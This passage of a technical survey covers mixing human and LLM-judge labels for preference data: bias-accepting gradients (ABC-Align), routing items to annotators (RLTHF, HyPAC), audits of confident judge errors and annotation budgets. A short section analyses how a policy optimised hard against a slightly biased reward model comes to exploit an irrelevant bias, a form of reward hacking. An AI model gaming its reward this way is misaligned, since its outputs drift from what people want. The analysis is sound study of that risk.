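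Random flips are also an unusually mild form of bias. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time, flipping 40% of the labels still leaves it the winner 58% of the time. A judge that favours long answers, however, can reverse the winner. The test with Qwen3-1.7B, which agreed with the larger model on 62% of pairs, is better evidence about such a judge, although we don't know how its errors compare with people's.

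### ABC-Align: accepting some bias

Frankel and colleagues argue that when human labels are scarce, insisting on an unbiased gradient costs too much precision. Their method, ABC-Align (for adaptive bias control), combines three gradients at each step:

- H, from human labels on n pairs
- M, from machine labels on the same n pairs
- U, from machine labels on N further pairs

Two weights, a and b, determine the mixture:

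gradient = M + a(H − M) + b(U − M)

The weight a controls how much of the human correction to apply. Setting a = 1 gives the unbiased gradient described above, with b in place of λ. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 trains the model on machine labels alone. Since M and U are equal on average, b affects only the noise. The bias is (1 − a)B, where B is the difference between the average machine gradient and the average human gradient.

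With unlimited machine labels and the best b, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n.

Raising a reduces the bias but lets in more noise from the human labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ideal weight:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

The error at that weight is a × S/n. The table works this out for B² = 0.01 and S = 1.

| Human labels (n) | Ideal a | Error at ideal a | Error with no bias (a = 1) | Error with machine labels alone (a = 0) |
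|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0091 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With 10 human labels, the ideal mixture has less than a tenth of the unbiased gradient's error but is barely better than using the judge's labels alone, and with 1,000 it is barely better than the unbiased gradient. Mixing helps most in between, where the judge's bias and the noise in the human labels cause about the same amount of error. The factor-of-two limit applies only to unbiased methods, so it doesn't rule out these gains.

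In practice B and S are unknown. For reward models and DPO, ABC-Align starts from human labels alone (a = 1, b = 0) and adjusts both weights after each step to reduce an estimate of the squared error. The squared length of the combined gradient is almost such an estimate, but it can also shrink because the judge's bias opposes the true gradient. To remove this effect, the method estimates the true gradient from one half of the human batch and the bias from the other, so that the two estimates don't share noise. Frankel and colleagues prove that over a long run, the average error approaches that of the best fixed pair of weights. Their experiments smooth one of the estimates over time, which weakens the guarantee.

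### Testing ABC-Align

In a small simulation with 50 human-labelled pairs and 5,000 machine-labelled ones, ABC-Align nearly matched training on machine labels alone when the judge was accurate, and gradually got worse as the judge's bias grew. The larger experiments used Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters.

Frankel and colleagues trained only the final layer of a reward model, which produces the score, on the Skywork Reward Preference 80K dataset, whose labels they treat as human. They kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the remaining labels. ABC-Align did best in all nine combinations. With 1% original labels and 20% flips, it picked the preferred answer in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the original labels alone.

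They also tried four other reward models as judges, one of them untrained. For DPO, they used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and flipped 10% of the labels to simulate a judge's labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs when 5% of the training pairs kept their original labels.

| Training and judge | Original labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, judge with 82% agreement | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
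| Reward model, judge with 74% agreement | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| Reward model, judge with 66% agreement | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Reward model, untrained judge with 50% agreement | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |
| DPO, 10% of labels flipped | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |

The untrained judge can't identify which answer people prefer, yet ABC-Align gained five points with it, about as much as it gained over PP-SSL with the useful judges. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra text or steadier training rather than the judge's verdicts. ABC-Align also did better with the judge that agreed on 74% of pairs than with the one that agreed on 82%, so differences of a few points may be partly due to chance.

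A test with fixed weights shows how much the accepted bias itself contributed. With 5% original labels and 10% flips, the best fixed mixture with bias scored about 69%, and the best without it about 67%. When each method tuned its own weights, ABC-Align scored about 68% and PP-SSL about 64%. About three points of ABC-Align's four-point lead therefore came from PP-SSL's poor tuning.

The DPO experiment is weak evidence about human preferences because its "human" labels came from a model. As Liu, Shi and Sun note, UltraFeedback consists of AI-generated feedback. A third experiment, on school mathematics, used an answer key as the source of the "human" labels. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Answers to 5%, 10% or 30% of the problems were checked against the key, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest.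 The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems when the share checked was 5% and 75.2% when it was 30%, 1.5 to 2 points ahead of PP-SSL.

### Small biases and hard optimisation

Developers disagree about whether a small, known bias is acceptable in a reward they will optimise hard. The best argument for accepting it is that an unbiased method is right only on average over many possible sets of human labels, and a team collects just one set. A reward model trained on that set has chance errors that are as fixed as any bias, and the policy can exploit both.

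A variant of the earlier example of the irrelevant compliment shows the effect of a. Suppose the starting model ends 1% of its answers with an offer of further help. People don't care about the offer, but the judge scores answers that include it one point higher. A reward model trained with a fixed a learns to score these answers higher by a gap of between 0 and 1 point, and the best policy multiplies the odds of an offer by e^(gap/β).

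| Weight on human correction | Learned gap | Answers with the offer, β = 0.1 | Answers with the offer, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.09 | 0.90 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| a = 0.91 | 0.08 | 2% | 98% |

The smaller bias is harmless when the penalty is strong but dominates when the penalty is ten times weaker. Human labels alone wouldn't reliably prevent this either. Among 500 human-labelled pairs, only about 10 would contain exactly one answer with the offer, and an estimate of the gap from those 10 pairs would typically be off by about 0.6 points. If that error favoured the offer, about 85% of answers would contain it even at β = 0.1.

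But a chance error is as likely to discourage the offer as to encourage it, and the next set of human labels will probably contain a different error. The judge's bias is in the same direction every time, so repeated rounds of training reinforce it. Liu, Shi and Sun describe averaging several reward models as a defence against reward hacking. Averaging can reduce errors specific to one model, but not a bias that all the models learn from the same judge.

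ABC-Align's formula for a does not account for a similar difference. It minimises the error of a single step, so n is the number of human labels in one batch, which was 16 for the reward models and 8 for DPO. Noise from small batches partly cancels over many steps, while bias accumulates. Suppose a team has 1,000 human labels and uses them in batches of 10, with B² and S as before. The formula gives a = 0.09 at each step. Over a long run, the noise in the unbiased gradient averages down to about S/1,000, or 0.001, but the squared bias at a = 0.09 stays at 0.0083. The better weight for the whole run is closer to 0.91. In the convergence proof by Frankel and colleagues, smaller steps likewise reduce the contribution of the noise but not that of the bias.

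ABC-Align also has to estimate the supposedly "known" bias from the same few human labels, as an average over all pairs. The offer of help affects only 2% of pairs, so it hardly changes B, and when B is small the method reduces the human correction. In the mathematics experiment, whenever the estimate of B² was negative, the method set it to zero, which made *a* equal to zero and left the answer key out of that step's update.

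Frankel and colleagues propose an extension that keeps a running average of the judge's gradient error and subtracts the part that would otherwise remain. The bias then fades as training continues, provided the model changes slowly enough for the average to keep up. The extension needs enough extra memory to store one more gradient, and the main experiments didn't use it. It also measures the judge's error only on the kinds of output that people have labelled, so a model that learns to write differently will need new labels.

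The experiments leave the dispute mostly open. The reward-model tests used fixed pairs, and nobody trained a policy against the resulting rewards. Accepting some bias helped in the mathematics test, which did involve optimisation, but scoring against an answer key can't detect a drift towards flattery or padding. For now, some bias seems reasonable in a short run with a strong penalty and very few human labels. Before a long run, a team should set *a* close to 1 or use the extension. A direct test would be to train policies against both kinds of reward model at several values of β and have people compare the outputs as the penalty weakens.

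## Deciding which items go to a person

The corrections described so far need people to label a random sample. In routing, a rule assigns every item to either a person or the machine for labeling, usually sending people the items the machine is most likely to get wrong.

Suppose a machine judge is right on 80% of 10,000 preference pairs, and a team can pay people to label 2,000 of them. The judge also gives a confidence score for each verdict, and it is right on only half of the 2,000 pairs where it is least confident. That group therefore contains 1,000 of its 2,000 errors. If people are always right, having them label those pairs raises overall accuracy to 90%, while having them label 2,000 random pairs raises it to about 84%.

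| Pairs that people label | Errors they fix | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 400 | 84% |
| The 2,000 least confident | 1,000 | 90% |
| 2,000 chosen by a perfect signal | 2,000 | 100% |

In general, the gain from routing is

share of items sent × (people's accuracy on those items − machine's accuracy on them).

For the pairs the machine is least confident about, the gain is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 10 points. But pairs that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If people were right on only 70% of these pairs, the gain would fall to 4 points, no more than reliable people would achieve on random pairs.

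Even with perfect annotators, 1,000 errors remain after routing, all in pairs where the judge was confident. How much routing helps therefore depends on how well the confidence signal separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Signals of doubt

The simplest signal is the confidence that a model states when asked for it. In 2023, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, compared this with a second signal, the variation among a model's answers to the same question. They had GPT-3.5 classify texts from six datasets and worded each question in seven ways, including as a true-or-false question, as multiple choice and as a leading question ("Do you agree?"). They measured the variation with entropy:

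entropy = −(sum over labels of p × ln p),

where p is the share of the seven answers that gave a label. Seven identical answers have an entropy of 0, a 6–1 split has 0.41 and a 4–3 split has 0.68.

GPT-3.5 labelled the items with the least uncertainty, and the datasets' original human labels covered the rest. Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the mixture. When 60% of the labels for news topics came from GPT-3.5, the classifier's macro-F1 was 0.80 with random allocation, 0.84 with stated confidence and 0.87 with entropy, compared with 0.88 for human labels alone. Entropy usually did better than stated confidence, but on a dataset of question types with the same share of machine labels, stated confidence scored 0.87 and entropy scored 0.81, slightly below random allocation.

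Repeating a question to GPT-3.5 in the same words was less useful because the model mostly gave the same answer, whether right or wrong.

A second model can also act as a critic. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label photographs, short texts and questions about medical scans. A critic then read each item with its label and estimated the probability that the label was wrong. The best critic was usually a different model, although GPT-4o did nearly as well on most datasets when it checked its own labels. Writing out reasoning before answering helped the critics more consistently than it helped the labeling models.

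Lin and colleagues replaced the most suspicious 10–34% of machine labels, depending on the dataset, with human labels. On five of the six datasets, models trained on the mixed labels came within two percentage points of those trained on human labels alone. However, they set that share equal to GPT-4o's actual error rate on each dataset, which a team wouldn't know in advance.

They also compared two ways to use the critic's estimates. A hard cut-off sends people every item above a certain estimated probability of error. Sampling gives riskier items a higher chance of review but can still select items that look safe. The training program can weight each human correction according to the item's chance of selection, much as Sargent's leaderboard method weights votes. This makes the correction unbiased, but a few items unlikely to be selected can dominate training. On photographs of cars, with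 a human budget of about 10%, sampling in proportion to the estimates produced a classifier with 12% accuracy, compared with 86% for the cut-off.

Lin and colleagues recommend the cut-off because it is simpler. But items below it have no chance of review, so no weighting can correct the errors among them.

Another approach is to predict the machine's errors from its past mistakes. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) trains a predictor on earlier human labels to do this, and combines its estimate with a score for how much the labelling model would learn from a human label on the item. The two can differ, because an item the model would label correctly may still be a useful example. Across three tasks, the combination improved on the best alternative by about 0.5 to 5 points on average. Such a predictor could learn to recognise confident errors, but only if people had labelled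 some of them.

### RLTHF: disagreement with a reward model

A reward model can also supply the signal. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", uses one to find preference pairs that a machine judge has probably mislabelled. The method works in rounds.

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria for a good answer.
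2. The team fits a reward model to these labels.
3. For each pair, it computes a margin: the reward model's score for the answer that the label prefers, minus its score for the other answer. It then ranks the pairs by margin. A large positive margin means that the reward model strongly supports the label, and a negative one means that it contradicts the label.
4. The program automatically flips the labels with the most negative margins. It finds the positive margin at which strong support begins and uses the same distance below zero as the cut-off. If strong support begins at +2, it flips labels with margins below −2.
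5. People label the pairs just above this cut-off, where the reward model gives the label little support or mildly contradicts it.
6. The team fits a new reward model to the human labels and the better-supported machine labels, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. By default, it includes each human label four times to give it more influence. It then returns to step 3.

A reward model can contradict labels it learned from. It has to fit all of them with one scoring rule, so it mainly learns the patterns that most of them follow. If GPT-4o usually prefers summaries that include a post's main point but occasionally chooses one that leaves it out, the reward model will give those occasional choices low or negative margins.

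Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset to concentrate the human labels, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, which compares dialogues for helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels on 6% of the dataset raised preference accuracy on separate test pairs from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. On TL;DR, which compares summaries of Reddit posts, human labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. At 6% human labels, the gain per label was about 16 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF, and about 5 times as large on TL;DR.

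Human labels on 6% of the pairs can directly correct at most 6% of the labels, far less than the 15-point rise on HH-RLHF. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the reward model applying what it learned from people to other pairs. A further test, which started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, supports this explanation. After five rounds without human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF was about 76%. Adding human labels, even on the right pairs, made almost no difference by itself because the remaining bad labels outweighed the corrections. Accuracy rose to 88% when the team also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful machine labels.

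No annotators took part in these experiments. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from the datasets and corrected them with a reward model trained on all the original human labels. They flipped every label the model contradicted, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, and treated the resulting labels as correct throughout. They did this because mistakes in the original labels tended to fall among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so the method would have learned from those mistakes.

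This makes the results look better than a team should expect from real annotators. After the flips, the labels match one reward model's judgments, so the experiment largely measures how well another reward model can learn to imitate that one. The first model applies a consistent rule, whereas people disagree with each other, especially on hard pairs. The experiment is good evidence that margins can identify labels that need changing, but the share of human labels needed in practice is probably higher than 6%.

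Small models trained on RLTHF's labels also beat their starting models more often than models trained on all the altered human labels did. The win rates were 58.1% versus 55.7% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% versus 60.2% on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to cleaner data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so we don't know whether people would also have preferred the outputs.

### HyPAC: a limit on the error rate

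RLTHF does not guarantee how accurate the final labels will be. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets a team set a maximum error rate, then searches for the cheapest routing rule that meets it. The rule sends each item to a fast model, a slower model that reasons at length, or a human expert.

Each item has an uncertainty score from 0 to 1, and two thresholds determine which labeler it goes to. The fast model labels items at or below the lower threshold, the slow model labels those between the two, and the expert labels those above the upper one. Raising either threshold saves money but usually produces more labeling errors.

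To set the thresholds, experts label a random sample. For every pair of thresholds, the program calculates how often the rule would have been wrong on the sample, then adds a margin for chance:

upper estimate = observed error + 1.645 × standard deviation / √m

Here m is the number of items in the sample, and the standard deviation is calculated by counting each wrong label as 1 and each right label as 0. The program chooses the cheapest threshold pair whose upper estimate is within the limit. With 300 labelled items and a limit of 5%, a rule that makes 9 errors passes, because its upper estimate is 4.6%, but a rule that makes 10 narrowly fails.

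The chosen thresholds are meant to keep the error rate on new items of the same kind within the limit for at least 95% of the random samples a team might draw. Zeng and colleagues compared this method with a rule based on CoAnnotating that omits the added margin and accepts any thresholds whose observed error is within the limit. That rule's error rate on new items exceeded the limit. The formula above is an approximation for large samples, and in some tests HyPAC also exceeded the limit more often than intended. Zeng and colleagues offer stricter formulas for small samples, but these save less money.

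On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, HyPAC cut the cost of labelling by 78.51% compared with using experts alone, with a 5% error limit. That figure depends on several choices:

- The experiment measured cost in tokens and priced each expert label at 32,768 tokens, the maximum length of a model's answer, instead of using real wages. The experts' labels were the benchmark's own answers.
- The saving applies only to the 200 test problems. It leaves out the roughly 270 expert labels used to set the thresholds. If we include them, labelling all 500 problems costs about as much as 320 expert labels, a saving of a little over a third. For a project with tens of thousands of items, the extra cost would matter much less.
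- The slow model was right on 96% of the problems, so its error rate was within the limit even without any experts. On logic puzzles, where it was right on 89%, HyPAC saved 46%.

Preference judges are usually much less accurate than this. In the opening example, a 5% limit allows 500 errors among the 10,000 pairs. If the judge's errors are spread evenly across the confident pairs, it mislabels one in eight of them, so it can label only 4,000 pairs before it reaches the limit, and people would have to label the other 6,000.

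HyPAC works with any uncertainty score, but a better score saves more. Its main experiments use one minus the average probability the model gave the tokens in its answer. On programming tasks, this score saved 86% on average, while stated confidence saved 71% and varied much more between runs. Many commercial models are offered without token probabilities, so teams that use them may have to rely on stated confidence or repeated answers.

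The limit applies only to the average over all items. A rule with a 5% error rate could be wrong on half the items in a topic that makes up a tenth of the data and right on everything else. The limit also applies only to items like those in the sample, so a team that starts labelling a new model's outputs should set the thresholds again.

### When the judge is confident and wrong

Routing assumes that a judge's uncertainty shows where it is wrong. Li and colleagues measured uncertainty by varying the prompt, and on all six datasets GPT-3.5 agreed with people less often when its answers varied more. Its stated confidence was much less reliable. It gave 94.3% of the news items a confidence between 0.8 and 1, which left little to distinguish them. On a dataset of sentence pairs that might be paraphrases, higher confidence went with lower agreement with people, so sending people the pairs with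 the lowest confidence could fix fewer errors than choosing pairs at random.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, but in the hate-speech study, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels also made some errors with high confidence.

Most of these signals are better at finding random errors than systematic ones. A judge that wavers between two answers will give different verdicts when the wording changes, but a judge that favours long answers may choose the longer one every time. Swapping the order of the answers reveals a position bias but not a length bias, and a critic that also favours long answers will approve the verdict.

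RLTHF can make systematic labelling errors worse. If GPT-4o consistently favours longer answers, the reward model learns that pattern and gives large positive margins to the labels that follow it, so the wrong ones appear reliable. When GPT-4o correctly chooses a much shorter answer, the reward model may give that label such a large negative margin that the program flips it without anyone seeing it.

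The best protection is to have people also label a random sample of the confident items. Xu and colleagues run a small check of this kind, in which people label fewer than one pair in a thousand, drawn from those with the largest margins. If people often disagree with the labels, the team rewrites the judge's instructions. The check can reveal that the judge is labeling by the wrong criteria, but the sample is too small to provide much information about narrower errors. HyPAC's random sample also contains confident items, but the method uses them only to estimate the total error rate.

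A larger audit can show what the errors have in common. Suppose the judge in the opening example has a length bias that affects 1,600 of its 8,000 confident pairs. In these pairs, it chose a much longer answer and was wrong half the time. People label a random 200 of the confident pairs.

| Confident pairs | Total | Judge's errors | Expected in audit | Expected errors in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
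| Judge chose a much longer answer | 1,600 | 800 | 40 | 20 |
| All others | 6,400 | 200 | 160 | 5 |

The audit finds about 25 errors, which puts the judge's error rate on confident pairs at roughly 12.5%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%. Twenty of the 25 come from a fifth of the sample, so a team that reads the errors and compares the answers' lengths should notice the pattern. The team can then send people all 1,600 pairs of that kind, which would raise overall accuracy from 90% to about 98%. Sending people 1,600 randomly chosen confident pairs instead would raise it to only about 92%.

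The team could also change the judge's instructions and relabel the affected pairs by machine, which would be cheaper. It would then need to check the result on a new random sample, because the new instructions may fix the old errors but introduce others.

An audit can easily miss rare errors. If a pattern affects 1% of confident pairs, a random sample of 200 contains only two examples on average, too few to identify the pattern. As the example of the irrelevant compliment showed, training can make these errors common. A team that suspects a particular bias should therefore also search for pairs that would reveal it and have people label them, keeping them separate from the random audit.

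The random audit also makes it possible to measure the judge's overall accuracy after routing. The judge is right on only 50% of the doubtful pairs, which alone would understate its accuracy, and on about 87.5% of the confident pairs in the audit. Weighting these figures by group size gives its true accuracy, 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 80%. With a hard cut-off and no audit, labeling more doubtful pairs would give no information about the other 8,000.

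## Spending a fixed annotation budget

The methods described so far take the number of human labels as given. In practice, a team has a fixed budget and must decide how to spend it. It can pay for labels on more items, labels from several people on each item, more skilled annotators, labels with more detail than "A is better", or machine labels. The best mix depends on prices and on whether the team wants to measure a model or train one.

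### What a label costs

Hakimi and colleagues reported the cost of their hate-speech labels in unusual detail. They paid six crowdworkers £9 an hour through Prolific, a recruitment platform. Including the platform's fee, 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each.

The 8.3 cents is an average over stages with very different costs:

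| Stage | Verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test: 50 comments, six people each | 300 | £18 |
| Pilot: 200 comments, six people each | 1,200 | £54 |
| Main round: 950 comments with three people each, 3,800 with one | 6,650 | £162 |
| Platform fee | – | £78 |

In the main round, people spent about ten seconds on each comment, and a verdict cost about 4 cents including the fee. The test and the pilot took 31% of the pay but covered 5% of the comments. Another 1,000 verdicts from the same six people would therefore cost about 4 cents each, but a team starting from nothing should expect to pay more because it would also have to fund a test and a pilot.

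Some costs don't appear in the total. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight people and kept six, and the listed pay matches six people's hours. An earlier pilot with a single overall question had produced poor agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175), so they redesigned the task. A domain expert then relabelled 120 comments to check the crowd's work. Machine labels have hidden costs too, because someone has to write and test the prompt and people have to label a sample to check the results. Hakimi and colleagues left out design costs for both people and GPT-5.2 because both used the same guidelines.

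Prices also depend on reading time. The comments had a median length of 14 words. Prolific's rate plus the fee comes to about $16 an hour, so $1 buys just under four minutes of an annotator's time. At that rate, the image questions that took MM-RLHF's annotators over eight minutes would cost more than $2 each.

Recruiting annotators, writing guidelines and running pilots cost about the same whether a team buys 500 labels or 5,000, so the team should set that money aside first and divide what remains.

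### Splitting the money between people and a machine judge

Suppose $500 remains for estimating how often people prefer model A to model B. A human label costs $1 and a machine label costs 1 cent. The team plans to use the corrected win rate described earlier. For a fixed weight λ on the machine labels, its variance is

variance = s²/n + t²/N

Here n items have both human and machine labels, and N items have machine labels only. The difference between the human verdict and the weighted machine verdict has variance s², and the weighted machine verdict has variance t².

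Let h be the price of a human label and m the price of a machine label. An item with both labels costs h + m, so one more dollar spent on such items lowers the variance by about s² / [n²(h + m)]. A dollar spent on machine-only items lowers it by about t² / (N²m). At the best split these two amounts are equal, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. Setting them equal gives

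N/n = (t/s) × √[(h + m)/m]

For the judge that agreed with people on 80% of pairs, with λ at about 0.61, s² is 0.160 and t² is 0.088. This makes t/s 0.74. The square root of the price ratio is √101 = 10.05, and multiplying the two gives an N/n of about 7.45. There are therefore 7.45 machine-only items for each item with both labels, at a combined cost of $1.01 + $0.0745. The $500 buys about 461 items with both labels and 3,435 with machine labels only.

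The variance is 0.160/461 + 0.088/3,435 = 0.00037, compared with 0.00050 for 500 human labels alone, so the standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.9. By giving up 39 human labels, the team gets the precision that about 664 human labels alone would give.

The optimal split depends on the square root of the price ratio, so a hundredfold difference in price justifies only about a tenfold difference in the number of labels, before adjusting for the judge's quality. Buying half or twice the optimal number of machine-only labels would raise the variance by about 4%, so rough guesses for s and t are enough.

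Choosing λ and the split together lowers the variance by another 1%. It also shows when machine labels are worth buying at all. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts, the lowest variance the budget can reach is

Var(Y) × [√((1 − ρ²)h) + ρ√m]² / budget

where Var(Y) is the variance of the human verdicts. Human labels alone give Var(Y) × h / budget. Machine labels therefore pay only if ρ exceeds 2√r / (1 + r), where r is m/h. At a hundredth of the human price, the threshold is 0.20. The judge in this example has a correlation of 0.60, well above it. But GPT-5.2's verdicts on GPT-4-1106-Preview had a correlation of only 0.18 with people's votes, so at these prices a team would do better to spend everything on people. If a machine label cost 10 cents, the threshold would be 0.57, and even the judge with 80% agreement would hardly be worth paying for.

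A team can also get more from each machine label at almost no extra cost by keeping the judge's probabilities instead of only its top choice. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They used the results in regressions corrected with 300 to 500 human judgments. Keeping the probabilities cut the error by 3% to 21% across the nine combinations of model and dataset. Since error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, this is like having 7% to 60% more human labels.

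These figures come from a correction that gives the machine labels full weight, like λ = 1. With this correction, two of the three models still did worse on the online comments than human labels alone. Wang and Li also tried learning from the human labels how best to use the machine output. This beat human labels alone in all nine cases, but using the probabilities instead of the top choice then improved results by only 0.6% to 4%.

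### More items or more raters

Asking two people about every pair seems more careful than asking one, but for a win rate it usually wastes money. Verdicts vary for two reasons. Pairs differ in how many people would prefer A, and people differ about the same pair. With k raters on each of n pairs, the variance of the win rate is

variance = (variance between pairs + variance within pairs / k) / n

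A second rater on the same pair reduces only the variation within pairs, while a rater on a new pair also reduces the variation between pairs. If each person matches the majority on 85% of pairs, as assumed earlier, and the contest is even, then the share of people who prefer A is either 85% or 15% on every pair. The variance is 0.35² = 0.1225 between pairs and 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 within pairs.

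| What 500 verdicts cover | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 pairs, one rater each | 2.2 points |
| 250 pairs, two raters each | 2.7 points |
| 167 pairs, three raters each | 3.1 points |

The calculation changes if each new item has a cost of its own. The item might be an AI agent's work on a task that takes hours to run, or a prompt that an expert had to write. If an item costs g before anyone judges it and each verdict costs h, multiplying the variance by the cost per item shows that a second rater pays when

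g/h > 2 × (variance between pairs / variance within pairs)

In this example, a second rater per item is worthwhile only if an item costs more than 1.92 times as much as a verdict, or more than $1.92 when verdicts cost $1. The best number of raters per item is roughly the square root of (within-item variance / between-item variance) × (item cost / verdict cost). For $10 items and $1 verdicts, that is about three.

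The other reason to pay for a second rater is to study the disagreement itself. One verdict per pair can't show which pairs divide people, how often two people agree, or what the majority thinks of a given item. Hakimi and colleagues paid for several verdicts only on their 1,200 evaluation comments, where they needed the majority verdict as the answer key.

The team can also use more accurate raters. Suppose each annotator gives the verdict the team wants with probability a, and the opposite verdict otherwise. These errors multiply A's measured lead by 2a − 1, so in a close contest the number of labels needed to detect the lead grows as 1/(2a − 1)². Raising a from 85% to 95% makes each label worth (0.9/0.7)² ≈ 1.65 of the old ones, which justifies paying up to 65% more per label.

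The hate-speech study allows a rough estimate of what an expert label is worth. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, while the crowdworkers' average kappa with each other was 0.47. If everyone was aiming at the same verdict and made independent errors, each kappa is about the product of two raters' correlations with that verdict. A crowdworker's correlation is then √0.47 = 0.69, and the expert's is 0.65/0.69 = 0.95. A label's value grows with the square of this correlation, so one expert label is worth about 1.9 crowd labels. An expert who charges ten times as much would be a poor buy, unless the crowdworkers share a misunderstanding, which extra crowd labels would not correct.

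### The case for labelling near-ties

A team estimating a win rate has to label a random sample of pairs, or at least know each pair's chance of selection. Training data doesn't have to be representative in this way, so the team can make more use of active selection when collecting it.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one verdict gives p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between two scores, where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 when p is 90% and 0.01 when p is 99%, so asking one more person reveals little when nearly everyone will prefer the same answer. By this measure, a verdict on an even pair gives almost three times as much information as one on a 90–10 pair, but the advantage disappears if people take three times as long to judge the even pair.

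Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, refine this idea. Many older methods label the pairs whose score gap is most uncertain. But if the estimated gap is 3, plus or minus 2, the first answer is almost certainly better despite the wide margin. If the gap is 0.2, plus or minus 0.5, the winner is still in doubt. Their greedy rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

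margin of error − |estimated gap|

which is −1 for the first of these pairs and 0.3 for the second. Once the value is negative, the pair needs no more labels.

Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a method that reduces all the uncertainties equally. In one constructed example, a reward model has to learn d separate quantities, one equal to a small number ε and the rest equal to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed grows as d/ε² for the equal-reduction method and as d + 1/ε² for the greedy rule. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200. The proof is about predicting the winner of every pair correctly, and they leave open how much that improves a language model trained on the resulting rewards.

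Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) report similar savings in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, which compares sampling schemes on 100 simulated items with hidden scores and verdicts generated from a formula. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and favours pairs with a large p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Randomly chosen pairs, scored with Bradley-Terry, needed more than 17,500 comparisons to estimate the hidden scores better than Swiss InfoGain did.

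However, 100 items form only 4,950 distinct pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. The simulation sorts a fixed list, which resembles ranking 100 models on a leaderboard, but preference data for training usually contains thousands of prompts, each with its own answers, and often only one verdict per pair. Nobody trained a model on the simulated comparisons. Working in rounds also makes annotators wait while the program processes each round's results.

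### Active selection in training experiments

Experiments that do train language models give conflicting results. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open-weight models from 12 families answered each prompt. A set of small reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then chose two answers for a large language model to judge, and its judgment was used in updating the reward models before the next batch.

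The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, pair an answer that looks very good with one that looks much worse, instead of seeking near-ties. Melikidze and colleagues tested each rule by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and by training a separate reward model. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting point, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
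|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that both look strong (MaxMinLCB) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3 32B's answer over Qwen3 0.6B's, with no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

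Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain from selecting which answer pairs to label instead of choosing them at random. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained writes the answers for each new round of labels. They kept the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies. Win rates were about the same as with random pairs and sometimes lower, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

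Both papers tested rules that favour large gaps, so the difference between near-ties and large gaps can't explain the conflict. The source of the answers is a better explanation. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent answers and some bad ones. A single model's answers to the same prompt are probably much closer in quality, which leaves little variation to select from. The results of Melikidze and colleagues fit this explanation, because rules that paired two strong answers also did worse than random selection in fine-tuning. By contrast, Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already have strong abilities from pre-training, and that their own answers are informative enough without selection. Testing one rule on answers from a single model and on answers from thirty, while training the same model each time, would help separate the two explanations.

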